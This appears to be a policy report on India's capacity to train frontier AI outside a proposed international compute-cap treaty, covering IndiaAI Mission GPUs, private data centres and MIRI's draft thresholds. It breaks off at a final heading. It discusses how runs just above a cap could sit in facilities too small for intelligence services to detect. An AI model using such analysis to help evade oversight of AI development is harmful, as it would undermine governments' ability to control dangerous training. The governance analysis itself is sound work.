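# India's capacity and incentives to train frontier AI outside an international agreement

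## What would it take to train frontier AI outside an agreement?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on thousands of linked computer chips, which adjust a model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale reached so far. Models have generally become more capable as training has grown larger, so some researchers want states to agree to cap that scale or to allow inspections of the largest runs. No binding agreement of this kind exists, and the declarations that governments adopted in 2026, including the one from India's summit in New Delhi, are voluntary.

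An agreement would bind only the states that joined it. India is an obvious candidate to stay out because it has a large software industry and built nuclear weapons without ever signing the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If India stayed out, its government or an Indian company might train a powerful model, or a foreign company might bring to India a training run that its home government had forbidden. In either case, India would be a non-member host, meaning a state outside the agreement whose territory is used for training that the members have forbidden or restricted among themselves.

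### What a training run consumes

A run needs chips, electricity, skilled people and money. Most of the chips are GPUs, processors that do a great many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has become the common yardstick, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare them. They measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the training. One formula ties these quantities together:

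training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is often about 40 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a month has about 2.6 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million operations in a month, or about 10^24 FLOP. A hundred H100s would take ten months to do the same.

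*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a training run by dividing its FLOP by the speed the chips actually achieve, which gives GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour), and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A month on 1,000 H100s is 720,000 GPU-hours, which would cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million. The paper studies Chinese companies using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips, and assumes that these chips reach only 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in the main phase of training. A count of chips therefore overstates what a poorly connected cluster can do.

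Renting compute for the final run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Before that run, engineers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu put the final runs at about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, also Chinese. A latecomer can skip some of this exploration by copying what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

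People with the skills to contribute to frontier research are harder to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them worldwide.

### How large the largest runs are

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the growth of AI. The largest training run in its published findings is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. That is equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for a little over 100 days and drawing about 125 megawatts continuously. At 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives about 145,000 chips for a run of that length, so the estimate implies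 either unusually efficient training or some use of faster, less precise arithmetic.

Developers have gone further since. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. OpenAI has not published how long the run lasted, but 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation would come to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

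About 10^27 FLOP is therefore a reasonable estimate for a frontier training run at the end of 2026, though it may be low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and its cost 3.5-fold a year. It also lists the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A 100-day training run using the whole site would come to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the formula.

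A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that in August 2026 the site it profiles had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. In the same proportions, a cluster of 290,000 would need about 250 megawatts and cost a little over $9 billion. Cooling and electrical losses would add 20 to 40 per cent to the power, bringing the total to between 300 and 350 megawatts.

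The leading companies build well beyond this. In November 2026, the three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, all in the United States, could supply 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts to their computing equipment. Operators divide such sites among many jobs and users, so their capacity is a poor measure of any single run, but it does show what frontier companies have to draw on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even with enough money, a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

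### What an agreement might restrict

Negotiators could limit the size of training runs, the ownership of chips, research that makes training more efficient, or some combination. They could also allow large runs but require developers to declare them and admit inspectors. A compute cap is a limit on training FLOP above which runs are either forbidden or subject to inspection.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full treaty text with specific numbers. MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example of an agreement, and no government has proposed it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto.

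Under Article IV, members would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training above 10^23 FLOP for existing models. The limit for existing models is lower because developers have released many powerful ones for anyone to download, and a state cannot recall them but can try to stop large modifications. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Under Article V, members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training thresholds. At 50 per cent utilisation and with faster 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster of that size would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

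These caps are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Grok 4 exceeded that level about 500 times over. The drafters defend the caps by arguing that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and that better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate they cite. Both points are reasonable, but accepting a cap they have already passed is a lot to ask of most AI companies, and governments might well settle on a higher one.

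### Matching the frontier and exceeding a cap

Whether India could train frontier AI outside an agreement is therefore two questions with very different answers. The first is whether India could match the frontier, at around 10^27 FLOP. The second is whether it could exceed a compute cap, which is a thousand times lower in the MIRI draft. The table applies the formula to both, assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days and the rental prices that Denain and Wu use.

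| Training compute | What it marks | H100-equivalents needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty: approval needed above this | 3 | $10,000–21,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 29 | $100,000–210,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on new training runs | 290 | $1–2.1 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (2025) | 145,000 | $0.5–1 billion |
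| 10^27 FLOP | Approximate frontier, end of 2026 | 290,000 | $1–2.1 billion |

The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, has tens of thousands of GPUs. On paper, that is far more than a training run above the draft's cap requires, but far less than a frontier run requires. The first comparison depends heavily on where negotiators set the cap. If they set it at 10^26 FLOP, exceeding it would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and India would have a much smaller margin. Grok 3, from early 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above that level, and the institute projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

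Exceeding a low cap would also be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would probably be weaker than many that anyone can already download. But under Article II of the draft, members would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. India could therefore end up in a serious dispute with the coalition over a model that is not very capable.

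The two kinds of run also differ in visibility. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A frontier run would be impossible to hide, and construction of its data centre would give the members perhaps two years' warning. A run just over 10^24 FLOP would fit in a facility that foreign agencies might miss.

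The gap between the two could narrow over time. If members stopped training larger models, the frontier would stay fixed while an outsider worked towards it. If training efficiency tripled each year, abilities that took 10^27 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 10^26 two years later, within reach of roughly 32,000 H100-equivalents. Efficiency would likely improve more slowly than that, because most of the people and companies behind such gains would be inside the agreement, and the draft would forbid them to continue the research.

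### Why one outsider matters to the members

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four states, including India, acquiring nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI agreement could not survive a similar failure, because a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and could impose sanctions. If those measures failed, they could act to disrupt the non-members' AI development.

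All of this assumes that superintelligence is near and that present methods cannot make it safe. A government that doubts either claim would still have a reason to worry about a capable non-member. It would have told its own companies to give up a valuable technology while a competitor kept developing it, perhaps with staff and customers who had left those companies. Each advance abroad would increase the pressure to quit the agreement.

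The drafters expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, or else suppress AI development outside it. But they concede that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if membership serves their interests. India is such a country, and it would not initially have a seat on the draft's Executive Council.

### Who would decide in India

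Responsibility is divided within the Indian government. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology makes AI policy and runs the IndiaAI Mission, so it controls the public supply of chips. The Ministry of External Affairs negotiates treaties. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates the two and has the most weight on questions of national security, which a cap on AI training would raise. India could stay out of an agreement without any formal act, but ratifying one would require approval from the Union Cabinet, which the Prime Minister chairs. Parliament would not have to vote on ratification, but it would have to pass any new law the treaty required.

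## How much computing power has the IndiaAI Mission secured?

The IndiaAI Mission has secured access to a little over 38,000 GPUs, but it owns almost none of them. Private cloud companies buy and run the chips. The Mission sets the rental price, decides who may rent at that price and pays part of the bill. This has made computing cheap for Indian startups and universities, but the chips are spread across about 15 companies, and Mission users occupy well under half of the chips.

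### How the Mission gets its chips

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) began seeking 10,000 GPUs in August 2024 with a request for "empanelment", which in India means a place on a list of approved suppliers. MeitY says more than 50 companies attended the first meeting for bidders. It told Parliament in *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) that 19 companies submitted proposals and 10 of those qualified.

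The ten companies then bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid, known as L1, became the Mission's price for that chip, and other companies had to match it to supply the chip. The ministry has since reopened the bidding, and newcomers may offer the existing L1 price or a lower one, as MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) explains.

The ministry did not promise to buy anything. Inc42, an Indian business news site, reported that under the tender terms, companies would stay on the list for 36 months and IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the Mission, would approve users. A supplier therefore pays for its own chips and earns nothing from the Mission until an approved user rents them.

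The bidding cut prices sharply. In the first round, E2E Networks offered the best-connected version of the H100 at Rs 170 an hour, compared with a market price of Rs 480, according to a price table from PIB, the government's press office. In the second round, CyFuture lowered the price to Rs 153, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The average lowest-bid (L1) price across all chip types is about Rs 115 an hour.

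The state then pays up to 40 per cent of the user's bill. With the full subsidy, the average price falls to Rs 69 an hour, close to the Rs 65 that the government advertises. But the average includes small chips such as Nvidia's L4, which is about an eighth as fast as an H100 and costs Rs 45 an hour before the subsidy. An H100 costs Rs 153 an hour before the subsidy and Rs 92 after it, the price that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave Parliament in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Anyone training a large model on the pool can therefore expect to pay closer to Rs 92 an hour, or about one US dollar, than Rs 65.

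Companies that build large general-purpose models may get better terms, though the reports conflict. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the scheme as saying that these companies get a 100 per cent subsidy. But the startup Sarvam AI, which has the largest known allocation, received Rs 98.68 crore towards a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40 per cent, according to the website veda.ng. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is to take a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in the company in return for the support.

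### How many GPUs there are

Published GPU counts differ mainly because they describe different stages. A company offers GPUs in its bid, agrees to supply them at the L1 price, and then has to buy and install them. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that suppliers had installed about half of what they had committed by June 2025, and that two of them, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet deployed any. The latest exact figure comes from a March 2026 parliamentary answer reported by the news agency IANS (2026).

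| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 | First-round offers from ten companies | MeitY |
| March 2025 | 14,517 | Offers at L1 prices | MeitY |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | 18,417 from the first round and 15,916 from the second | PIB |
| June 2025 | 17,300 | Installed GPUs | Inc42 |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | GPUs "onboarded" | The Morung Express |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | GPUs "onboarded" | IANS |

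"Onboarded" appears to mean that a supplier has committed the chips, whether or not they are running. Seven companies bid in the second round, and four of them were new, which raised the number of suppliers from 10 to 14. By mid-2026 the government was reporting 15.

The safest figure is 38,000 GPUs, and higher totals deserve caution. Vaishnaw announced in February that another 20,000 GPUs would arrive "in the coming weeks" and take the total past 58,000, according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026). A headline in Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) put the total at 45,000 in June 2026, perhaps including part of the promised addition. But in November the government's Digital India page still gave "more than 38 thousand".

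The quality of the pool has probably fallen as it has grown. Business Standard reported in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that the first round consisted mostly of strong chips, with 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which have more memory, among its 18,693 GPUs. The second round's price list also includes chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon, and several of Nvidia's smaller or older models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh for *India's AI compute race* (2026) that a major portion of the GPUs are better suited to running finished models (inference) than to frontier training.

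The state has few chips of its own. In early 2025 its AI supercomputers had 656 A100s, the generation before the H100, and the national supercomputing programme was commissioning another 1,132 GPUs. MeitY has since ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi. That would equal roughly 1,100 H100s if the ministry's figure and the H100's are for the same numerical precision.

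### How much of the pool Indian users have taken up

*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, reports just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026. A letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng repeats, puts the number in use at 7,418, out of 12,638 that IndiaAI had assigned and 33,099 that suppliers had committed. The think tank's figure is close to the number assigned, so it may include many GPUs that users had reserved but not started using.

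The GPUs seem to be underused partly for administrative reasons. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically, but a committee reviews larger ones and announces its decisions monthly, according to IndiaAI's portal. An approval lapses if the user does not start within 30 days. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also blames slow installation and users' lack of money for their share of the bill.

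On H100s, the 5,000-hour limit allows about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval from inspectors. Indian officials therefore already review almost any single request for subsidised chips large enough to concern such a treaty, so the government would find it hard to claim ignorance if someone used the pool to break a compute cap.

By mid-2026 the Mission had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours (9.3 million), according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If every chip were an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be:

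9.318 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

All the projects together would then have about one seventy-fifth of the compute of a frontier run.

The official number of hours is probably incomplete, however. Sarvam's reported allocation was 4,096 H100s for six months, which is about 18 million GPU-hours and nearly double the official figure for all 237 projects. The subsidies are also too large for the official number of hours. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the total allocated at about Rs 1,326 crore. Spread over 93.18 lakh hours, that would be more than Rs 1,400 an hour, nine times the full L1 price of an H100. Most likely, the ministry counts its model builders' hours separately.

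The subsidy figure allows a rough check on the total. If the subsidy covered users' entire bills at Rs 150 an hour, the average L1 price for high-end chips, it would pay for about 88 million GPU-hours, or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the first estimate. But the allocated money is paid out only as users run their jobs, and by February 2026 IndiaAI had received only Rs 401 crore from the government for the whole Mission. Mission users have probably consumed well below 10^26 FLOP, and that compute is shared among many separate projects.

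### What the pool could train as one cluster

Suppose instead that all 38,000 GPUs were H100s in a single cluster, and that one team had them for 90 days:

38,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about a quarter of Grok 4's training compute and an eighth of the approximate frontier at the end of 2026. It is an upper bound that the real pool could not come near.

In a training run, each chip processes part of the data, and the chips must combine their results every few seconds before any of them can continue. Inside a well-built data centre, special cables and switches make this exchange fast. The Mission's GPUs are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. Ordinary links between those cities would leave most of the chips waiting. Large developers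 do train across several sites, but they build dedicated connections to do so.

The mix of chips makes such a training run even harder. A cluster runs only as fast as its slowest chips unless engineers divide the work unevenly, and chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon need different software. Many of the smaller chips would be useless for this purpose. The government would also have to persuade or compel some 15 companies to remove their other customers, and the reported tender terms don't give it the power to compel them.

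The largest single block of chips, the 4,096 H100s that the cloud company Yotta installed for Sarvam, is a better guide to present capacity. These chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is far less than frontier training runs use, but it would take them only about a week to exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### The new terms of October 2026

In October 2026 officials told Business Standard that Indian demand for the GPUs was too low and that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell capacity to anyone in the world. Suppliers had asked for this to stay profitable until demand in India rose. They would charge foreign customers commercial rates, since the L1 prices are for approved Indian users. Some suppliers have plans much larger than the Mission. Yotta alone plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta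 to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026).

The government also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of time on them from the winning bidders and allocate it as users apply, so the state will bear the risk of idle chips. That is 438 million GPU-hours, which at the average L1 price of Rs 115 per hour would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half of the Mission's five-year outlay. A longer commitment should lower the hourly price (E2E's first-round price for an H100 fell from Rs 170 to Rs 130 per hour with a year's rental), but newer chips cost more. The Mission will probably need additional funding to carry out the plan.

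The purchase would give the government a guaranteed claim on a large number of similar chips, which it has lacked. If one supplier put 10,000 H100-equivalents in one building, a 90-day run could reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The permission to sell abroad would make it easier for a company to bring a modest run to India from a country that had forbidden it. IndiaAI's committee reviews users who want the subsidised price, but a foreign developer paying commercial rates would presumably not need its approval.

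In the same month, startups were complaining that they could not get GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that new GPUs would take three to six months to arrive. Investors told the newspaper that access had become a bigger problem than price, and that customers willing to commit for three years had the best chance of getting capacity.

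Officials and founders can both be right because they are describing different things. Juspay wants current chips that it controls all year round. The Mission offers approved applicants a mix of chips, and one consultant, Abhijeet Kate, told Singh that leases stop after seven days, which is risky for a company in the middle of adapting a model. A worldwide shortage of memory chips is also delaying new hardware. Idle chips in the pool are poor evidence that India could quickly assemble a large new cluster, because the government would face the same wait for new hardware as Juspay.

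### Does compute take too much of the budget?

Compute takes over 40 per cent of the Mission's allocation. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, by the physicist and columnist Sahdev (2026), argues that this is a mistake. Sahdev's reasons are that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and that a GPU bought now will be nearly worthless in about eight years. Meanwhile, text and speech in Indian languages are becoming harder to collect, because machine-written text is filling the web and the last speakers of some languages are dying. Sahdev would keep the existing subsidies but spend any additional money on recordings and archives. Subbarao similarly argues that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a shortage of Indian-language text.

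The government replies that a few corporations own the advanced computing elsewhere and so shape who gets to innovate, while a cheap shared pool lets startups and universities take part. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, expects India to need up to 200,000 GPUs as millions more people use AI (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). Das and Aryan (2025), in *Push for more AI funds*, reported that suppliers and startups wanted the Mission's total budget doubled, partly to subsidise more GPUs, though an official said the ministry was not considering it.

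Sahdev is right about the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, which is probably what matters for Indian-language services. But the argument fails for a country that wants to match the frontier, because frontier training runs keep getting more expensive. Waiting for cheaper chips would leave India further behind.

For frontier training, though, how the Mission distributes its GPUs may matter more than how much of the budget they take. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that the government should concentrate the GPUs on a few deserving developers, because frontier models benefit disproportionately from scale. Subbarao would give small allocations to many researchers and startups first, and more to those who show results. The Mission has mostly spread its chips widely, with Sarvam as the main exception. Of the 190 projects it had approved by March 2026, 78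 belonged to government bodies and 27 to academics and researchers.

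## Could India's private data centres host a frontier run?

No private data centre in India could host a frontier run at the end of 2026. The largest clusters that Indian companies are now installing could complete about a sixth of such a run in 90 days. The plans for 2027 and 2028 are much bigger, and one order, if it goes through, might match the frontier of 2026. But American companies will own or rent most of the announced capacity, and an Indian government could do little with those chips even if it seized the buildings.

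### What a training site needs

An ordinary data centre runs thousands of unrelated jobs, such as hosting websites and storing bank records. Each job fits on a few machines, so the distance between machines matters little. Running a finished AI model is similar, because a handful of chips can answer a user's question without exchanging data with the rest. But a training run needs a fast network joining all its chips.

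Engineers pack the chips tightly to keep the cables short, which concentrates the heat. Nvidia's GB300 system puts 72 Blackwell GPUs in one cabinet, which draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 10 for a cabinet of ordinary servers. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. Converting an older building requires new pipes, new electrical equipment and sometimes stronger floors.

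A training site can be far from its users, however, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, so a remote industrial town such as Jamnagar, on the Gujarat coast, is as suitable as Mumbai.

### What Indian companies are building

Yotta, which supplied the chips for Sarvam, has gone furthest. In February 2026 it promised that a single cluster of 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, costing more than $2 billion, would be running by August. The date then slipped, as Ruchica S (2026) recounts in *Nvidia After Jensen Huang. Are India's AI Chip Deals on Track?* In May, Yotta and its partner Gorilla Technology gave a delivery date of 30 September. Gorilla's chief executive later expected the first chips in mid-October and the whole cluster by the end of November.

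It is also unclear whether Yotta will house the whole cluster at one site. Nvidia says Yotta's cloud has more than 20,000 of these GPUs and campuses in Navi Mumbai and Greater Noida, which are over 1,000 kilometres apart. If Yotta splits the GPUs between the two campuses, a single training run could not easily use all of them.

Yotta's next plan is several times larger. Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, told Business Standard in August that the company was "in the process of ordering" 45,000 GB300s and 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. The Rubin chips and their networking would cost about $7.5 billion, roughly seven times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Gupta expected deliveries between March and June 2027, and expected the site, the 120-megawatt D4 data centre in Delhi, to be working between May and August. Those dates look optimistic given the delays to the first cluster.

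D4 also looks too small. *抢跑算力时代* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that AM Intelligence, a Hyderabad company in the same group as the renewable-energy firm Greenko, plans to put 9,000 Rubin GPUs into a 30-megawatt data centre. At that rate of 3.3 kilowatts per GPU, D4 would hold about 36,000 Rubins with no capacity left for the GB300s, so Yotta would need a second site or a much larger building.

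Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System* reports that AM Intelligence's order is binding, with delivery due in the first quarter of 2027. The company wants to build a gigawatt of capacity, but it would be spread across India, the United States, Finland and Malaysia.

The engineering company Larsen & Toubro (2026) announced in August that it would install a cluster in Chennai for Together AI, an American company that rents out computing for AI. w.media's *L&T partners with Together AI to deploy NVIDIA B300 infrastructure* (2026) gives its size as 10,000 B300s, which are Blackwell Ultra GPUs in a different housing. L&T calls this India's largest single cluster, though Yotta's would be twice the size if it works as a single cluster. The Chennai cluster should need only about a tenth of the 250 megawatts that the first phase of its campus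 is designed for.

### Reliance at Jamnagar

Reliance Industries, India's largest company by market value, has the most ambitious plan and the clearest record of delay. Its gigawatt-scale project is in Jamnagar, and Outlook Money describes it as a partnership with Google Cloud. In June 2026, the company told shareholders that the first 120 megawatts would be ready by the end of the year (*49th AGM Transcript*, 2026). The initial GB300s would be equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s, and the full 120 megawatts could hold the equivalent of over 200,000.

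The plan had shrunk by 30 October. In Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), finance chief V. Srikanth tells analysts that 44 megawatts would be done in "four to six months", or between late February and the end of April 2027. Another 120 megawatts was planned but would "take some time". The 44 megawatts are probably the initial fleet promised in June. At the ratio Reliance gave shareholders, they would power the equivalent of about 73,000 H100s.

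Those equivalents overstate the site's capacity for training because Reliance calculated them "on an AI-inference basis", meaning for running finished models. Blackwell chips have a bigger advantage over the H100 in inference than in training, where a GB300 is worth about two and a half H100s.

In June, Meta agreed to lease a separate building at Jamnagar, where Reliance will deliver 168 megawatts within two years, with an option for more. Reliance will design, build and run the facility, which will serve Meta's worldwide operations, including its AI computing, according to the joint statement in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). Meta will also pay the full cost of power and water (Constantin, 2026, *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*). Srikanth told the analysts that the GPUs at a site Reliance is building for a large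 cloud company, evidently this one, are "to the hyperscalers account", meaning that the cloud company pays for them. Reliance supplies the building shell, the electricity and the telecom links.

### The other foreign projects

Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Adani's data-centre joint venture, AdaniConneX, is one of Google's partners there. Adani announced its own plan in February 2026 to invest $100 billion by 2035 and expand to five gigawatts. Because that target is so far off, it is weak evidence of what India could train in the next few years.

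The Tata group is building data centres through HyperVault, a business of its software company TCS. TCS has announced a large AI campus in Telangana. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to become HyperVault's first customer, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly expanding to a gigawatt later.

Microsoft and Amazon already run cloud data centres in India, and in December 2025 both promised to expand. Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion by 2029, and Amazon pledged $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, including retail. Neither pledge can be used to estimate how many chips the company will install. Cloud companies usually spread a region's servers over several buildings so that one failure doesn't take everything down, but a large training run needs its chips close together.

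Headline totals for this investment are doubtful. Constantin writes that more than $400 billion flowed into India's AI ecosystem in a year. Most of that must be pledges, since gross foreign direct investment in India across all industries is closer to $80 billion a year.

### From megawatts to chips

A GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of processors and networking in the cabinet. Cooling and electrical losses bring that to about 2.5. Companies often do not specify whether a site's megawatts cover the computing equipment alone or the whole building, so the Meta site has a range:

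168,000 kW ÷ 2.5 kW ≈ 67,000 GPUs, if 168 megawatts is the whole site

168,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 84,000 GPUs, if it is the computing equipment alone

That is equivalent to 168,000 to 210,000 H100s. In 90 days they could perform 5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. Meta will probably install newer chips by 2028, which would raise the total.

For Yotta's 45,000 GB300s, the number of chips is already known:

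45,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 70 per cent of Grok 4's training compute and a third of the approximate frontier at the end of 2026. The estimate assumes that Yotta puts all the chips in one well-connected cluster and gives the whole cluster to one customer.

The Rubin order could support a larger training run. Business Standard reports that Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's training performance, but such gains rely on very low-precision arithmetic, which is harder to train with. In 16-bit arithmetic, which the H100 figures use, Rubin's performance is closer to 1.6 times Blackwell's. The 50,000 Rubins could therefore perform between 0.6 × 10^27 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

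The table applies the same assumptions to the main projects. Companies have not said which chips will go into the Google and OpenAI sites, so those rows assume GB300s.

| Project | Stage | Size | 90-day run (FLOP) | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta, first cluster | Due by end of November 2026 | 20,736 GPUs | 1.6 × 10^26 | Nvidia, for part; Yotta's customers |
| Reliance, own fleet | Under way, due early 2027 | 44 MW | 1.4–1.7 × 10^26 | Reliance and its customers |
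| L&T, Chennai | Contract signed, August 2026 | 10,000 GPUs | 0.8 × 10^26 | Together AI |
| AM Intelligence, Hyderabad | Ordered, due early 2027 | 9,000 Rubins | 1.1–2.4 × 10^26 | An American customer, at first |
| Yotta, GB300s | Order in preparation, August 2026 | 45,000 GPUs | 3.5 × 10^26 | Not announced |
| Yotta, Rubins | Order in preparation, August 2026 | 50,000 GPUs | 6–14 × 10^26 | Not announced |
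| Meta, Jamnagar | Agreed, due by June 2028 | 168 MW | 5–6.5 × 10^26 | Meta |
| OpenAI with Tata | Agreed, February 2026 | 100 MW at first | 3–4 × 10^26 | OpenAI |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Announced, October 2025 | About 1 GW | 30–40 × 10^26 | Google |

Of these, only the Yotta Rubins and the Google site could reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the compute used for frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be above 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2027, when a run on Yotta's Rubins could finish, and about 10^28 FLOP when Meta's building is due.

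If the members of an agreement froze their largest training runs at the 2026 level, the Rubin GPUs Yotta has ordered might be enough to match them.

The L&T, Yotta and Reliance clusters are the strongest candidates for training sites. L&T lists training among its cluster's purposes, and Reliance's GB300s come in liquid-cooled cabinets with fast internal links. However, Reliance talks mostly about serving its phone customers, and may have bought a network with less bandwidth between cabinets than would suit a large training run. AM Intelligence also aims to run very large models. Either company could upgrade its network, at some cost and with a delay, if a customer wanted to train.

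### Who controls the chips

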